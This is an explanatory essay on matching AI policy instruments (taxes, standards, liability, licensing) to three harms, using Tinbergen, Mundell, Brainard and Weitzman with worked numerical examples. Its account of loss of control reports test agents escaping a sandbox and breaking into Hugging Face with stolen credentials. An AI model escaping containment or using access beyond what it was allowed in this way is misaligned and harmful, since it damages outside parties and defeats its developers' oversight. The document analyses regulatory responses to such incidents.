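# Matching policy instruments to different AI harms: taxes, standards, copyright, liability and licensing

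## Which AI harms and which policy instruments are in question?

Governments have several ways to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does. They can tax an activity, set rules for it, demand permission before it starts, make someone pay for the damage, or spend public money on protection or on the people who lose out. Economists call each of these a policy instrument, meaning something a government can set in order to move an outcome. The outcome it wants to reach, such as a ceiling on the risk of a catastrophe, is a policy target. Much of the argument about AI law is about how to match the two, and whether one broad law could serve for every harm. (Under Tinbergen's rule, an old result in economics, a government that wants to hit several independent targets exactly needs at least as many independent instruments.)

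US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to a count by the tracking service MultiState cited in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). That was nearly double the previous year's number, and almost 150 of the bills became law. The press calls all of them "AI legislation", whether they deal with fake campaign videos or rogue AI systems.

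### Three harms

Income loss means earnings that people lose because AI does their work or competes with it. In an early example, freelance writers' monthly earnings on one online labour platform had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT came out, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 independent experts. A company sold a useful product and thousands of clients lawfully chose what to buy, so nobody committed a wrong in the ordinary sense. The writers bear the loss, and some can reverse it by moving to other work, though perhaps for less pay. Money can repair most of the harm because most of it is financial.

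This kind of loss is also partly a transfer between people. Suppose a client used to pay a writer $500 for a brochure and now gets one just as good from a chatbot for $20. The writer is down $500, the client is up $480 and the AI company has taken in $20. If the writer finds nothing else to do, the $500 has simply changed hands. If the writer sells the freed week to someone else for $300, society has the brochure and an extra week of useful work, less whatever the chatbot cost to run, but the writer is still $200 worse off. (It is only partly a transfer because nobody gains from the worry, or from a skill that goes to waste.)

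Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose with the help of AI. A common example is a fraudster who uses a language model to write thousands of phishing emails, each tailored to its recipient. Victims can usually identify what they lost, but how far the harm can be undone varies widely. A bank can return stolen money, but nobody can reliably recall a fake sexual image once it has spread, and no payment would bring back people killed by a biological weapon that a chatbot helped someone make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Even where money would repair the damage, the person who owes it may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

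Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against the intentions of those who run it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported for the Associated Press that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, dated 16 November 2026, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that hundreds of agents took part, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch.

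It is not obvious who the wrongdoer is in a case like this, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The state blames OpenAI, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" once the company chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The victim was just as hard to name in advance. Hugging Face was attacked this time, but by the state's account almost anything that relies on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk next time.

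Hugging Face can repair its servers and add up the bill, so money can remedy much of the harm in this instance. It would not remedy the worst cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the phrase "loss of control" for those cases, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The July attack falls short of that. The report also judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but it drew on evidence from before December 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. California uses the phrase more loosely, for any episode in which a developer loses control of its agents, and alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 of these during testing. The looser sense is more useful for choosing instruments, because courts and regulators already face the smaller episodes.

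The three harms can overlap. A person could instruct an AI system to escape oversight, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Someone can use a clone of a singer's voice to cheat the singer's fans and take the singer's work.

Still, the differences between these harms matter a lot in deciding which are externalities, meaning costs that an activity puts on others and that its price leaves out. Factory smoke is the textbook case. Loss of control fits the definition well. California makes an externality argument in legal terms when it says that businesses, governments and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Misuse fits too, at least when a developer sells a tool at a price that leaves out the harm criminals do with it. Lost income mostly does not fit. The writer's loss comes through the market price of writing,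 and somebody else gains from the lower price. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and do not normally treat it as a reason to have less of the activity. It does raise the question of who should share in the gains, which calls for different policy tools.

### The instruments

Taxes raise money and make the taxed thing more expensive. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, is meant to raise the price. The government sets it equal to the external cost, so that whoever pays it has a reason to take that cost into account. Transfers, such as unemployment benefit, give people money. Public funding pays for things that protect or help the public, such as independent tests of AI systems, faster vaccine development or software that finds and patches security holes.

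A standard is a binding limit or requirement on conduct, technology or performance. For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents or face civil penalties. Whether a tax or a standard works better for a given harm depends largely on what the regulator knows about costs and damage. Licensing is stricter than a standard because the activity or release cannot go ahead without official permission. Some researchers have proposed licences for training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power.

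Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Property rights give someone control over a thing, so that others must ask permission and perhaps pay to use it. Copyright does this for creative works, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act does something similar for performers by extending their publicity rights to AI-generated voices.

### Acting before the harm or after it

Licences and mandatory tests apply before any harm occurs. Orders to take down a fake image come afterwards, as do most transfers to people who have lost work. Liability acts both before and after harm, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out. Companies pay after the harm, but the prospect of paying gives them a reason to be careful beforehand.

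One rule of thumb is that prevention is worth more when a harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast for any remedy to arrive in time. But prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, they may well restrict too much. Waiting lets them learn from actual harms, but only after people have suffered them. The two approaches also differ in who bears the initial cost. Under rules set in advance, developers pay for compliance first and typically pass the cost on to customers. Under liability, victims bear the loss first and then have to seek compensation, which can be slow and expensive. People who each lose a little may never sue, even if their combined losses are large. Freelance writers whose earnings each fell by 5.2% might not sue even if they had someone to sue.

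The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a broadly similar scheme, which groups risks into five areas and matches responses to their urgency and consequences. It recommends prompt containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, and monitoring and early adjustment for harms that build up gradually, such as AI's effects on employment. Developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse.

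That last piece of advice has a gap, though. The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was still experimenting with the models, so a check at release would have come too late. For loss of control, checks may have to come before risky experiments as well as before product launches.

### How much does precision help?

Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six categories: misinformation and disinformation, bias in automated decisions, privacy and surveillance, economic harms from automation, security threats, and psychological harms. They describe the list as "neither mutually exclusive nor comprehensive". For example, a shop that uses AI to charge each customer a different price might invade privacy, overcharge people and discriminate by race. The list leaves out environmental damage and the use of copyrighted work in training because it covers harms from using AI, not from making it.

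The six categories mostly sort harms by the kind of injury. Income loss fits clearly into one of them, but misuse appears under several, and loss of control has no category of its own. SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models, falls under security threats. Lawmakers can use this sorting to see what needs repair, but knowing how a harm came about is more useful for deciding whom a law should bind.

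They mainly argue that the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, the more effective their interventions are likely to be. They compare Colorado's AI Act, which is about biased decisions, with SB 53. In their view, one big "AI bill" would not do the job of both, and states will probably need many bills. A lawmaker could easily conclude otherwise, since reporters called both laws landmark AI legislation.

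To decide which actor should be responsible, Curl and Rozenshtein borrow a principle from tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. It places responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a chatbot gives false medical advice and a patient follows it, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company running the service could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the content, and the patient could have checked with a doctor. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that reasonable people will disagree about which of these was cheapest. They lean towards holding developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable failures, and users responsible for deliberate misuse. They argue for precision using examples like these and do not compare how precise and vague laws have performed, so their claim is best read as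 a sensible presumption.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate argument that supports the same conclusion. It distinguishes the regulatory target, the thing a rule governs, from the regulatory objective, the result the rule is meant to achieve. (Economists call this objective a policy target.) Software that screens job applicants and software that screens tenants raise much the same worries about fairness, so one rule can cover both. A general-purpose model may write both children's stories and legal documents. Those uses share technical features, such as the model's size and the computing power behind it, but neither feature is a good guide to any particular harm. Rules for the model itself are therefore broad but shallow, and Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and impacts.

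This seems right for most misuse and for AI's effects on particular jobs, but weaker for loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an experiment and had no customer, so a law about hiring tools or medical chatbots would not have covered them. The way the developer ran its tests needed a rule.

People can agree on a detailed list of AI harms and still disagree about how likely each one is, and much of the choice of instrument depends on that judgement. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, assigned a policy response to each of 28 concerns. Its recommendations included general nonregulatory policies for displaced workers, such as help with job dislocation; general regulation for the concern that AI will make bioweapons easier to create; AI-specific nonregulatory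 measures for superintelligent AI; and no new policy for mass unemployment. It recommended AI-specific regulation for only four of the 28. The next year, California and New York regulated frontier AI developers over catastrophic risks.

### Four questions for stretching an existing law

Lawyers often find an existing instrument to use against a harm, so nobody picks a new one. Stretching means using a legal regime for a harm that its triggers, remedies or institutions were not made for. It is fast because no legislature has to pass anything. Four questions help to judge whether a stretch is likely to work. They are a working checklist, not a doctrine that courts apply. The second and fourth draw partly on Curl and Rozenshtein's points about least-cost avoiders and enforcement.

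1. Does the harm trigger the law? Copyright law, for instance, responds to copying. A writer can lose every client to a chatbot that never copied a line of the writer's work.
2. Does the law bind the actor who can prevent the harm? A fraud statute binds the fraudster, who may be out of reach, while the developer could perhaps have made the tool refuse.
3. Does its remedy repair or deter the harm? Compensation can repair lost earnings. For an irreversible catastrophe, only deterrence is left.
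4. Can its institution judge the matter? A court or agency needs legal authority, technical knowledge, and access to the facts.

In California's suit, the second question is easier to answer than the first. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine against conduct that endangers or obstructs the public at large. On the first question, the state argues that OpenAI's practices put infrastructure and the public at risk, but a court has yet to decide whether software testing inside a company counts as a public nuisance. The allegation that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards is a more familiar kind of legal claim, but it depends on what the company promised. On the second question, OpenAI ran the tests and could have run them differently, although an order against it would not bind the other labs that OpenAI says have the same problem.

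According to Boone, the state wants OpenAI to remove the danger, pay civil penalties and give up the profits from the practices it objects to. These remedies could deter OpenAI and perhaps its rivals, but they do less for Hugging Face. The fourth question looks like the hardest. A judge in San Francisco would have to decide what counts as adequate containment of an experimental AI system, and the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI has so far answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If the state wins, the judge may end up writing something very close to a safety standard for one company.

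## What does Tinbergen's rule say, and does it apply to AI?

Jan Tinbergen, who became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau in 1945, wanted to know when a government could reach several economic goals at once. He gave his answer in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). In a 1956 article with the same title, the econometrician Henri Theil wrote that it was hard to find an earlier systematic analysis as clear and simple.

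Tinbergen's rule, that hitting every target exactly takes at least as many independent instruments as targets, comes from counting equations and unknowns. Each target adds an equation that the policy has to satisfy, and each instrument adds an unknown that the government is free to choose. In symbols:

y = Ax

Here x is the list of instrument settings, y is the list of changes in the targets, and A is a table of effects. Each entry in A is the number of points one unit of an instrument moves one target.

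If a government has fewer instruments than targets, its policy is usually what Tinbergen called "inconsistent or contradictory", because no setting of the instruments satisfies all the equations. If it has more instruments than targets, the policy is indeterminate. Many settings would work, and the government needs another criterion, such as cost, to choose among them.

### One tax for three harms

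Suppose a government measures income loss, misuse and loss of control on three indices, each starting at 100, and wants to cut each by 10 points. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Its only instrument is a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process. Some people have seriously proposed such a tax. One unit of the tax cuts income loss by 2 points, because more expensive AI leaves more work for people. It cuts misuse by 0.5 points, because fraudsters pay for tokens too, and loss of control by only 0.1 points, because developers run slightly fewer agents.

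Meeting the income goal requires a tax of 5 units, the misuse goal 20 and the loss-of-control goal 100, but the government can choose only one rate. By this arithmetic, a tax of 100 units would cut an income-loss index of 100 by 200 points, which is impossible. A much lower tax would already stop people from using AI for harmless purposes.

So the government has to compromise. Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, treated this as a problem much like a shopper's. The policymaker has a preference function, which scores every combination of outcomes, and picks the instrument settings with the highest score that the economy allows. Theil made the function quadratic, so that large misses count for much more than small ones. The simplest version is to add up the squares of the three misses and make the total as small as possible:

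(10 − 2x)² + (10 − 0.5x)² + (10 − 0.1x)²

The best tax is 26/4.26, or about 6.1 units. It cuts income loss by 12.2 points, misuse by 3.1 and loss of control by 0.6. The total of the squared misses falls from 300 with no tax to about 141, but the government is still far from two of its three goals.

This compromise also changes very little when estimates of the neglected harms change. If experts decide that loss of control is more dangerous than they thought, and the government now wants a cut of 20 points there instead of 10, the best tax rises only from 6.1 units to 6.3.

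Giving more weight to a harm does not help much when the only available instrument barely affects it. If the government keeps the original goals but counts a squared miss on loss of control 100 times as heavily as the others, the best tax is 23.8 units. Income loss then falls by 47.6 points, almost five times the goal, and loss of control falls by 2.4.

### Adding two more instruments

The government in this example now gets two more instruments. Access rules govern who may use the most capable models and for what. One unit of access rules cuts misuse by 2 points and loss of control by 0.5, but does not affect incomes. A development standard covers how developers train and test models. One unit of it cuts loss of control by 2 points and has no other effect.

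| Points cut per unit | Token tax | Access rules | Development standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income loss | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Only the tax affects income loss, so it has to be 5 units. That cuts misuse by 2.5 points, and the access rules have to cut the other 7.5, which takes 3.75 units. Together, the tax and the access rules cut loss of control by about 2.4 points. The development standard has to cut the remaining 7.6, which takes 3.81 units and lets the government meet all three goals exactly.

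The zeros make this example unusually easy, because the government can work down the table one harm at a time. If every instrument affected every harm, the government would have to solve for all three settings together, and the departments in charge would have to coordinate more.

### When another instrument adds nothing

Only independent instruments count. Suppose that instead of access rules the government adds a levy on data-centre electricity, and one unit of it cuts income loss by 4 points, misuse by 1 and loss of control by 0.2, exactly double the effects of the token tax. Whatever mix of the two taxes the government chooses, income loss will fall 20 times as far as loss of control, so for these targets the two taxes amount to one instrument.

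The same is true of an instrument whose effects are a blend of others. A package with one unit of token tax and one unit of access rules adds nothing for a government that already has both. The table's rank is the largest number of columns you can pick so that none is a blend of the others. A government can reach any three goals it chooses only if the rank is three.

Instruments that nearly duplicate each other cause a less obvious problem. If the electricity levy cut loss of control by 0.3 points per unit instead of 0.2, and the government cared only about income loss and loss of control, the two taxes would be independent and the equations would have a solution. But that solution would be a levy of 95 units and a token tax of minus 185, a vast subsidy for using AI that no finance minister would adopt. It is also sensitive to the estimate of 0.3. If the true figure were 0.25, the levy would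 have to be twice as high, at 190 units.

Sometimes one instrument is enough because the goals happen to match its effects. If the government wanted cuts of 10, 2.5 and 0.5 points, 5 units of token tax would deliver all three. But if any one of those goals changed, the tax alone could no longer meet all three.

Whether two instruments are independent also depends on the targets. Interest rates and government budgets both work mainly by raising or lowering total spending, so they are a poor pair for achieving full employment and stable prices separately. They can be independent for a different pair of targets.

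### Which instrument for which target?

The algebra behind Tinbergen's rule doesn't pair each harm with its own law. In the example, the token tax affects all three harms, and the right development standard depends on the settings of the other two instruments. The idea of pairing comes from Robert Mundell, who argued in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (1962) that policymakers should pair each policy with the objective it influences most. Economists call this assignment.

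Mundell considered a country with a fixed exchange rate and no trade controls. Its government has two targets, full employment without inflation and balance-of-payments equilibrium. It also has two instruments, the interest rate and the budget. Raising the interest rate and tightening the budget both reduce spending at home. A higher interest rate also attracts money from abroad, so it has relatively more influence on the balance of payments than the budget does.

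Suppose the country has full employment but a payments deficit, and it uses the budget to fix the deficit. It raises taxes, people buy fewer imports and the deficit closes, but the economy falls into recession. The central bank then cuts interest rates to restore employment. Spending recovers, but investors move money to countries with better returns, and the payments deficit ends up larger than it was at the start. Each further round of tax rises and rate cuts makes things worse.

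If the central bank deals with the deficit instead, it raises interest rates, and the government cuts taxes to prevent unemployment. The tax cuts bring back only part of the deficit, so each round moves the country closer to both targets. The instruments and targets are the same in both versions. As Mundell put it, Tinbergen's principle is about whether a solution exists and where it is, and a government can still move away from a solution that exists.

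In the AI example, suppose a labour ministry sets the token tax, a consumer regulator sets the access rules and a safety agency sets the development standard. At first each ignores the others and chooses 5 units. Misuse falls by 12.5 points and loss of control by 13, both more than intended. The regulator then eases the access rules to 3.75 units and the safety agency eases its standard to 3.5. After the safety agency corrects its standard once more, to 3.81, no further changes are needed, even though the three bodies never met. If the labour ministry controlled the access rules instead, tightening them would not save any jobs.

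### Ceilings

Tinbergen's rule is about hitting targets exactly, and much of AI policy does not require that. A government that sets a ceiling on the risk of a catastrophe would also accept any lower risk.

This weakens the rule a lot. If the three goals are cuts of *at least* 10 points, 100 units of token tax would meet them all, ignoring the limit on how far an index can fall. One blunt instrument can meet any number of ceilings on harm, as long as it reduces every harm and its cost doesn't matter.

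Suppose each unit of each instrument costs society $1 billion in lost output and paperwork. Meeting all three ceilings with the tax alone would cost $100 billion. The cheapest way to meet them with all three instruments is the earlier combination of 5 units of tax, 3.75 of access rules and 3.81 of the standard, which costs about $12.6 billion. There is still a case for using several instruments, but it rests on their lower total cost.

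Meeting one ceiling can also mean meeting others. If the government wants cuts of at least 10, 2 and 0.4 points, the 5 units of tax it needs to meet the ceiling for incomes will also cut misuse by 2.5 points and loss of control by 0.5. The ceilings on misuse and loss of control then do not bind, meaning that the government would meet them anyway, so it can leave them out when it counts its targets. How many ceilings bind depends on how large one thinks each risk is. Someone who thinks AI systems are very unlikely to escape human control can accept the algebra and still see no need for a development standard.

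### Uncertain effects

The discussion so far assumes that the government knows exactly what each instrument does. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that when it does not, the best policy generally uses all the available instruments, even when there is only one target. The predictability of an instrument's effect then matters as well as its average strength.

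Take the misuse goal alone, a cut of 10 points, and suppose that access rules cut misuse by 2 points per unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1. (Roughly, the true effect could easily be 1 or 3.) A government that ignored the uncertainty would choose 5 units. It would be right on average, but every extra unit also magnifies its error. The setting with the smallest expected squared miss is the average effect times the goal, divided by the square of the average effect plus the variance:

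(2 × 10) / (2² + 1²) = 4 units

The expected cut is only 8 points, so the government deliberately aims for less than its full target. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, traces this caution to Brainard and gives Blinder's version for central bankers: work out the right policy as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". This advice applies when policymakers are unsure how strong the instrument's effect will be. *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules*, from the Bank of England, credits Theil with showing in 1964 that policymakers should act as if they were certain when the only unknowns are outside shocks that add to the outcome.

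Suppose a second instrument against misuse, perhaps better fraud detection at banks, has the same average effect and the same uncertainty as the first. Under Tinbergen's rule it is unnecessary. But if the errors in the two are unrelated, the best policy uses about 2.2 units of each, and the expected squared miss falls from 20 to 11. Investors hold several shares for much the same reason. The gain disappears if both instruments fail together, as two access rules might if somebody stole the model and ran it privately.

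Brainard's result seems to me more relevant to AI than Tinbergen's count, because the effects of AI laws are usually uncertain. But doing less is harder to defend when the harm is loss of control. In the formula, overshooting by 5 points is exactly as bad as falling 5 points short. If falling short could mean a catastrophe and overshooting means some wasted testing, a government unsure how well its standard works may have reason to do more.

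### How well does the rule fit law?

Tinbergen's method came from a planning office with a working model of the economy. *The Old Theory of Economic Policy and the New Institutionalism* likens the approach to systems analysis in engineering. According to Theil, the Dutch plan for 1955 used 27 equations, and the planning bureau had about ninety employees. *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* notes that economists of that period were fairly confident they could find the right model. But when Theil compared 134 of the bureau's forecasts with the outcomes, the predicted changes were on average only 70% of the actual ones. He attributed most of the error to bad guesses about outside conditions.

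AI law has nothing like those 27 equations. The fall in freelance writers' earnings after ChatGPT suggests roughly how large one harm is, but not how much a token tax would reduce it. Loss of control is hard even to measure. A regulator could count episodes like the 80 or more that California alleges at OpenAI, but the harm people fear most has never happened, and fewer small episodes might not mean that a large one is less likely. If the development standard in the example were half as strong as the government thought, loss of control would fall by 6.2 points instead of 10, and the government might never find out.

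The targets are in dispute too. Theil's compromise requires weights for how much missing each target matters. Ragnar Frisch, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics with Tinbergen, wanted to set these weights by asking policymakers which trade-offs they would accept. Later planners doubted that the average policymaker could answer. It is hard to imagine a legislature agreeing on how many lost jobs are as bad as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of a catastrophe.

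The number of targets is partly subjective. This example has three harms, Curl and Rozenshtein have six categories, and ITIF listed 28 concerns. ITIF's list does not imply a need for 28 instruments, because many of the concerns move together and many of the ceilings may not bind.

Counting instruments is no easier. SB 53 is one statute, but a legislature could strengthen its reporting duties without changing its penalties. A single "AI bill" could contain a tax, a licence and a liability rule. Tinbergen's rule therefore concerns how many separate things the law lets a government adjust, and it cannot settle whether a state should pass one AI law or many.

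The zeros and near-zeros in the table are more useful than the exact numbers. A lawmaker can see without an econometric model that a tax on tokens gives a developer little reason to build a better test environment. Lawmakers can use these low entries to apply the rule, looking for harms that no proposed instrument would affect much and for proposals that would all affect the same harm in the same way.

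### Evidence from climate policy

Climate policy is a better place to test these ideas, because economists can estimate the instruments' effects and costs. Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, modeled US electricity in two stages, lasting 5 and 20 years. Companies in the model generate power from coal, gas or renewables. In the first stage, they can also make renewables cheaper for the second through research and learning from experience.

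Fischer and Newell's model has three market failures. Power companies do not pay for the damage from their carbon dioxide. Companies capture only half the value of their research because others copy the results, and only half the value of what they learn from experience, for the same reason. Fischer and Newell showed that the best policy needs three instruments: a price on emissions, a subsidy for research and a subsidy for renewable generation.

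They first tried six policies one at a time. Each had to cut emissions by 4.8%, as much as a price of $7 per ton of carbon dioxide would, so that the policies differed only in cost.

| Policy used alone | Setting needed for a 4.8% cut | Cost compared with an emissions price |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions price | $7 per ton | 1.00 |
| Emissions performance standard | 765, then 743 tons per gigawatt-hour | 1.41 |
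| Tax on fossil-fuel power | 0.83 cents per kilowatt-hour | 1.61 |
| Required share of renewables | 6.0%, then 9.6% | 2.04 |
| Subsidy for renewable power | 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour | 2.47 |
| Subsidy for renewables research | 88% of research spending | 12.49 |

The emissions price cost $0.24 billion a year, before counting the benefits to the climate. The research subsidy was so expensive because nearly all its emissions cuts came in the second stage, after companies had passed up cheap cuts in the first. When Fischer and Newell varied their assumptions, the subsidy cost from 3.5 to 44 times as much as the emissions price, but no other single policy cost less than the emissions price.

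Then they combined the three instruments. With a 50% research subsidy and a subsidy of 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for renewable power, an emissions price of $4.50 was enough for the same 4.8% cut. The package produced a surplus of $0.04 billion a year instead of a cost of $0.24 billion.

This is good support for using several instruments, but Fischer and Newell simulated only modest emissions cuts and left out breakthrough technologies. Each of the six policies could reach the emissions target alone, so combining them only lowered the cost, as with the ceilings above. Most of the reduction came from the emissions price. On their own, the research subsidy in the package would have cut emissions by 1.4% and the subsidy for renewable power by 0.3%. The US National Academies' *Limiting the Magnitude of Future Climate Change* (2010) cites the study as evidence that pricing alone will not achieve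 the necessary cuts. That goes further than the model, in which pricing alone reached the target at a higher cost.

The most useful lesson for AI may be that Fischer and Newell counted market failures rather than harms. Carbon dioxide was the only harm in their model, but dealing with it cheaply still took three instruments. Loss of control could also require several instruments if developers neglect the damage to outsiders and do too little safety research because their rivals can copy it. Income loss is different because it is mostly not a market failure. It also arises in the climate model, where the $7 emissions price had a small net cost, but electricity consumers lost $15.5 billion a year while the government took in $16.4 billion. Returning any of that money to consumers would take a separate decision.

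Governments can rarely choose the ideal mix of instruments. Bennear and Stavins (2007), in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, argued that using several instruments for one environmental problem can be justified when there are several market failures and the government can correct only some of them at a time, or when it faces a constraint it cannot remove, often a political one. The economist Arik Levinson quotes their remark that overlapping instruments are "the norm, rather than the exception" in climate regulation.

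A political constraint can make a seemingly useless instrument useful. Suppose the legislature in the AI example refuses to set the token tax above 3 units. Income loss then falls by only 6 points, and neither the access rules nor the development standard can make up the difference. One unit of the electricity levy, which has exactly double the effects of the token tax, supplies the missing 4 points. The effects on misuse and loss of control are then the same as with a token tax of 5 units.

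Bennear and Stavins also warned that many of the combinations of policy instruments that governments use may lack any such justification. The levy is worth having only while the cap on the token tax lasts. If the legislature lifts the cap but keeps the levy, companies will pay two taxes when one would be enough.

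## When is a tax better than a standard?

A government can get a factory to cut its smoke with a corrective tax or a standard. Under a tax, the factory pays for every ton it emits and decides how many tons are worth cutting. Under a standard, the government sets the number of tons and the factory finds out what the cuts cost. According to *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997), taxes fix the marginal cost of compliance (the cost of the last unit) but leave the amount of compliance uncertain, while limits fix the amount and leave the marginal cost uncertain.

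### With full information

Suppose a factory emits 20 tons of smoke a year. The first cuts cost almost nothing, but the marginal cost rises by $2 with each ton cut and reaches $10 after 5 tons of cuts. The neighbours would pay $15 a ton for the first cuts. That marginal benefit falls by $1 with each ton cut, so it is also $10 after 5 tons. A further cut is worth more than it costs only up to that point.

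A government that knows all this can order the factory to cut 5 tons, or it can tax smoke at $10 a ton. Under the tax, the factory makes every cut that costs less than $10 a ton, which comes to 5 tons, and pays tax on the other 15. The air is just as clean as under the order. Martin Weitzman pointed out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the tax does not save the government any research, because finding the right price takes the same information as finding the right quantity.

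### When costs are uncertain

Weitzman asked whether a tax or a limit works better when the government has to choose before it knows the factory's costs. Suppose the marginal cost is equally likely to be $2 higher or $2 lower than expected at every level. The factory will find out which, but the government has to set one tax rate or one limit and keep it for a while.

A factory ordered to cut 5 tons of pollution cuts 5 tons, whatever the cost. Under a tax of $10 a ton, it cuts 4 tons if costs are high and 6 if they are low. The tax gets larger cuts when cutting is cheap, but it leaves the air sometimes dirtier than planned and sometimes cleaner, and the neighbours lose more when the factory cuts a ton too little than they gain when it cuts a ton extra.

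The tax's advantage is bigger here. If costs are high, cutting the fifth ton would cost $11 and be worth $10.50, so skipping it saves 50 cents. If costs are low, cutting the sixth ton costs $9 and is worth $9.50, a gain of 50 cents.

If the neighbours' marginal benefit is still $10 at 5 tons but falls by $6 with each additional ton instead of $1, the missing fifth ton would have been worth $13 and the extra sixth ton is worth only $7. The tax then loses $2 in either case, and the limit is the better choice.

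Weitzman's general result covers both cases:

Δ = (σ² / 2C''²)(B'' + C'')

Δ, the advantage of the tax, is the expected net benefit under the best tax minus the expected net benefit under the best limit. σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost. It is 4 here, because the error is always $2 up or down. C'' is the slope of marginal cost, which is 2. B'' is the slope of marginal benefit, and it is negative because each further cut is worth less than the one before.

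| | B'' | Calculation | Δ | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | −1 | (4/8)(−1 + 2) | +0.5 | Tax |
| Second case | −6 | (4/8)(−6 + 2) | −2 | Limit |

The formula combines the two effects in the example. Under a tax, letting the factory respond to its true costs saves σ²/2C'' on average, which is $1 here. The resulting swings in air quality cost the neighbours σ²/2C''² times the steepness of their marginal benefit, which is 50 cents in the first case and $3 in the second. So the tax does better than the limit when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse when it is less steep. More uncertainty about costs widens the gap between the two but doesn't change which one is better.

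Setting the wrong tax can be much worse than setting the wrong limit. If the slope of marginal cost in the first case were 0.5 instead of 2, a $2 error would change the factory's emissions by 4 tons instead of 1, and Δ would be −4. Weitzman thought planners would often prefer limits because they are better for "avoiding very bad planning mistakes".

A tax can also do better when it covers many firms. Suppose ten small factories replace the big one in the second case, and their cost errors are unrelated. Under a tax, the factories with low costs cut more and those with high costs cut less, so the total hardly changes. The tax then beats a separate limit for each factory by 70 cents, whereas it lost by $2 with one big factory. The gain disappears if all ten have the same error. Frontier AI developers are probably more like one big factory, because there are only a few of them and they use similar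 methods.

### What the formula assumes

Weitzman assumed that both marginal curves are roughly straight near the best outcome, and that the government's error moves the cost curve up or down without changing its slope. He also assumed that firms learn their own costs and then choose the cheapest response. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), which he wrote with Torben Mideksa, finds that the rule still works for several governments affected by each other's pollution, as long as their uncertainties are independent. Each government compares its own two slopes.

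The assumption that has caused the most trouble is that errors about costs are unrelated to errors about benefits. Weitzman dealt with correlated errors in a footnote. If cutting smoke tends to be expensive when it is most valuable, a tax makes the factory cut more when cutting is worth less. The correction is to subtract the covariance of the two errors, divided by C'', from the tax's advantage. In the first case, a covariance of 2 lowers that advantage by $1, from +0.5 to −0.5.

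Stavins argued in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (1996) that this footnote deserved much more attention. He found that, with plausible numbers, a positive correlation can reverse the usual advice to use a tax, while a reversal from limits to taxes is less likely. *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (Berreby, Wang and Wang, 2021) models a pollutant that accumulates and crosses borders, such as carbon dioxide, and finds that correlated shifts in the two curves matter as much as the slopes.

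For AI, the cost of restraint and its benefit are probably positively correlated. When a new model is far more capable than the last one, the developer loses more revenue by holding it back, and a careless release may also do more damage. A fixed tax would then restrain developers least when a careless release would do the most damage.

### Combining a tax with a limit

Governments can combine a tax with licences. In *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed issuing a fixed number of pollution licences, charging a fee for every ton beyond them and paying a smaller subsidy for every ton below them. Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2003) describes the fee as a ceiling on the licence price and the subsidy as a floor.

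In the second case above, the government could require 5 tons of cuts, charge $11.50 for each ton the factory falls short and pay $8.50 for each extra ton. The factory would cut 4.75 tons if costs were high and 5.25 if they were low, which is exactly right both times. This beats the plain limit by 25 cents and the plain tax by $2.25. (It is perfect only because the example has just two possible cost levels. With more, the hybrid gets close.)

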